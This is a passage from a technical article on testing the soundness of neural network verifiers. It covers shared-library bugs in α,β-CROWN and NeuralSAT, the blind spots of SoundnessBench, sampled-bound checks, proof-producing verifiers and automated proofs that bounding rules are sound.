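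Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the bug because both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. When two tools share a library, their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between independent tools. A competition that compares answers would have found no disagreement between these two. Even a tool that computes its own bounds may share a solver with other tools, and several of the 2026 entrants use Gurobi. The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the bug using the new test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Three of SoundnessBench's designers had helped develop the library.

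### What the planted counterexamples miss

A tool that answers "unknown" can't fail this test. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT issued no false certificates on the transformers, but they didn't verify any of the ordinary transformer instances either. The same is true of PyRAT on average pooling. In these cases, the absence of false certificates is almost no evidence that the tool is sound.

The benchmark can also miss large bugs. Zhou and colleagues put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four small ReLU networks. In one experiment, they shrank the input region and all the intermediate intervals towards the values at x₀. Neither tool issued a false certificate until the shrinkage reached at least 26%, and on one network it took about 50%. In another experiment, they made the tools discard randomly chosen branches without checking them, and the first false certificate appeared only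 when 38% or more of the branches were discarded.

The paper presents these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but they also show how much can go wrong before the benchmark detects it. The planted points lie at 98% of the radius or beyond, so shrinking the region by just over 2% excludes them all. The damaged verifier is then unsound, but its bounds are too loose to prove the property in the time allowed, so it returns "unknown". As developers tighten a tool's bounds, an old bug can begin to produce false certificates.

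The networks are also small, and the counterexamples are hidden only from existing attacks. The 2026 competition used its own version of SoundnessBench, with 60 instances on two networks. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of them and Vibecheck for 39, so most were no longer hidden from the strongest tools. This version has only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU, whereas all the bugs found with the original benchmark were in networks with average pooling, tanh or attention.

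SAT-ReLU, the other benchmark with known answers, tests whether verifiers miss solutions or report ones that don't exist, because half of its 100 logical formulas have a solution and half don't. It uses only fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Ladner and colleagues list scoring against known answers as an idea for future competitions, so in 2026 a false certificate was apparently penalized only if another tool found a counterexample, even when the instance already had a known one.

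A tester can also catch errors without knowing the right answer. ReluSplitter, another 2026 benchmark, makes verification problems harder by rewriting a network into an equivalent one. Because the networks are equivalent, a property must hold for both or neither, so a tool that returns "verified" for one and "violated" for the other is wrong about one of them.

### Comparing bounds with sampled runs

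All these tests check only the final answer. ACT also checks the bounds inside the verifier, using a method that its developers credit to Liu and Sui (2026). It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares each neuron's value with the bounds it has computed for that neuron. If a value falls outside its interval, the interval is wrong, and the developer can start looking for the error there.

In the three-neuron network with the constant 4.9, an interval of [−1, 0.5] for the first neuron led to a false certificate, because the true interval is [−1, 3]. About 72% of random inputs from the square push the neuron above 0.5, so comparing its value with the interval on a single run will probably expose the error. A tester who looked only at the output would need to find a counterexample to the property, and only one in 2,400 random inputs is a counterexample.

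The check is weaker when there are many inputs. Consider a neuron that adds up 784 pixels, each between −1 and 1. Its true range is from −784 to 784, but in random images the pixels mostly cancel out, and the sum is typically within about 16 of zero. A million random images would almost certainly stay between −100 and 100, so an interval of [−100, 100] would pass the check although it is nearly eight times too narrow. A tester could expose this error by setting every pixel to 1, but in deeper layers, finding the input that maximises a neuron's value is itself a hard verification problem.

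A failed check proves that a bound is unsound, but no number of passed checks can prove it sound. Comparing intervals also misses mistakes that leave every interval correct, such as skipping one of the branches. ACT's ten errors in 2026 could be such mistakes, or bounds that failed only at points ACT didn't sample.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also output a proof of each "verified" answer for a separate program to check. The verifier is a large program written for speed, and it may take hours to find the proof. The checker can be small and simple because it doesn't have to search. If the checker accepts the proof, a bug in the verifier's search no longer matters.

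The three-neuron network with the constant 5.2 has a short proof of this kind. The verifier splits the square according to the sign of y = 1 + x₁ + x₂, the input of the first neuron, and gives a formula for each branch:

if y ≥ 0, then f = 0.2 + 3(1 − x₁) + (1 + x₂)

if y < 0, then f = 1.2 + 2(1 − x₁) + 2(1 + x₂).

Both brackets are nonnegative because x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so f is at least 0.2 in the first branch and at least 1.2 in the second. The checker computes f in each branch, multiplies out the right-hand sides to confirm that they equal f, and checks that the multipliers in front of the brackets aren't negative. It also confirms that the two branches cover every input, so a proof that omits a branch fails.

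The checker can do all this with exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof. However, the proof still applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed network, which rounds. The checker must also parse the network and the property independently. If it relied on a library that parses average pooling incorrectly, it could accept a correct proof about the wrong network.

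Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods are specific to one verifier and can't test the soundness of most others. *Marabou 2.0* lists the operations for which Marabou can produce proofs.

| Proofs available | No proofs available |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, "either/or" combinations of linear constraints | sigmoid, tanh, softmax, products of two neurons, rounding, clipping |

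Every operation in the first column consists of finitely many linear pieces, like the ReLU in the example. The second column includes tanh, softmax and products, so proof production could not have covered the networks on which Marabou 2023 failed. Clipping is unsupported even though it also consists of linear pieces, which suggests that some of these gaps remain only because support has not been implemented yet.

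Proofs of this kind can also be too large to handle easily, because they need a set of multipliers for every branch the verifier closes, and β-CROWN can create a very large number of branches for one property. Ladner and colleagues cite more recent work on proofs from the developers of Marabou and NeuralSAT, and describe requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

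### Proving a bounding rule for every interval

Proving a verifier's answers correct requires a new proof for each instance. Researchers have also automated proofs that a bounding rule is sound wherever a verifier applies it, which need to be done only once per rule.

For a single activation function, the method treats l, u and y as unknowns and asks a solver for values at which the rule fails. For CROWN's upper line for an unstable ReLU, the question is whether there are numbers with l < 0 < u and l ≤ y ≤ u such that

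u(y − l)/(u − l) < max(y, 0).

The solver finds no solutions, and its search covers every such interval rather than only those a tester chose, so the line is sound on all of them. For the unsound upper parabola u(y − l)²/(u − l)², the same question has solutions, such as l = −1, u = 3 and y = 1.

*ConstraintFlow* (2024) provides a small programming language for writing such rules and a procedure that tries to prove them sound. To test it, the researchers inserted random bugs into the rules of existing verifiers. They replaced plus with minus or maximum with minimum, used a lower bound where the rule needed an upper one, or referred to the wrong neuron. The procedure detected the bugs for every type of operation, usually in less than a second for simple ones. Composite operations took longer, but finding a bug was always faster than proving the correct rule, because a single counterexample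 shows that a rule is unsound.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) proves that this kind of argument is valid. Its procedure, ProveSound, applies the rule to a symbolic network, in which variables stand for actual numbers. If the rule is sound there, it is sound on every concrete network within the procedure's size limits. If the proof fails, ProveSound returns values that a developer can turn into a concrete network on which the rule is unsound. But for rules that call an optimiser or trace bounds back through earlier layers, as CROWN does, the proof may fail even though the rule is sound.

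The size limits can matter in practice. The experiments in *ConstraintFlow* used 2,048 neurons for weighted sums but only 10 for max pooling, which outputs the largest value in a window. Ten neurons are enough for a 3×3 window but not for a 4×4 one.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses a solver to develop new rules. When the solver rejects a candidate rule, a cost function uses the counterexamples to estimate how far the rule is from being sound. An estimate is needed because the soundness condition covers infinitely many possible bounds, so a program can't count how many the rule gets wrong. The search uses these estimates to compare two unsound candidates and improve the better one. A poor estimate only slows the search, since the solver must still prove a rule sound before it is accepted.

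These proofs cover a rule as its developer wrote it in a special language. A fast verifier usually runs separate code for graphics processors, and somebody still has to show that this code follows the rule. For example, a proof of the rule for average pooling would not have revealed that auto_LiRPA applied it to the wrong windows.
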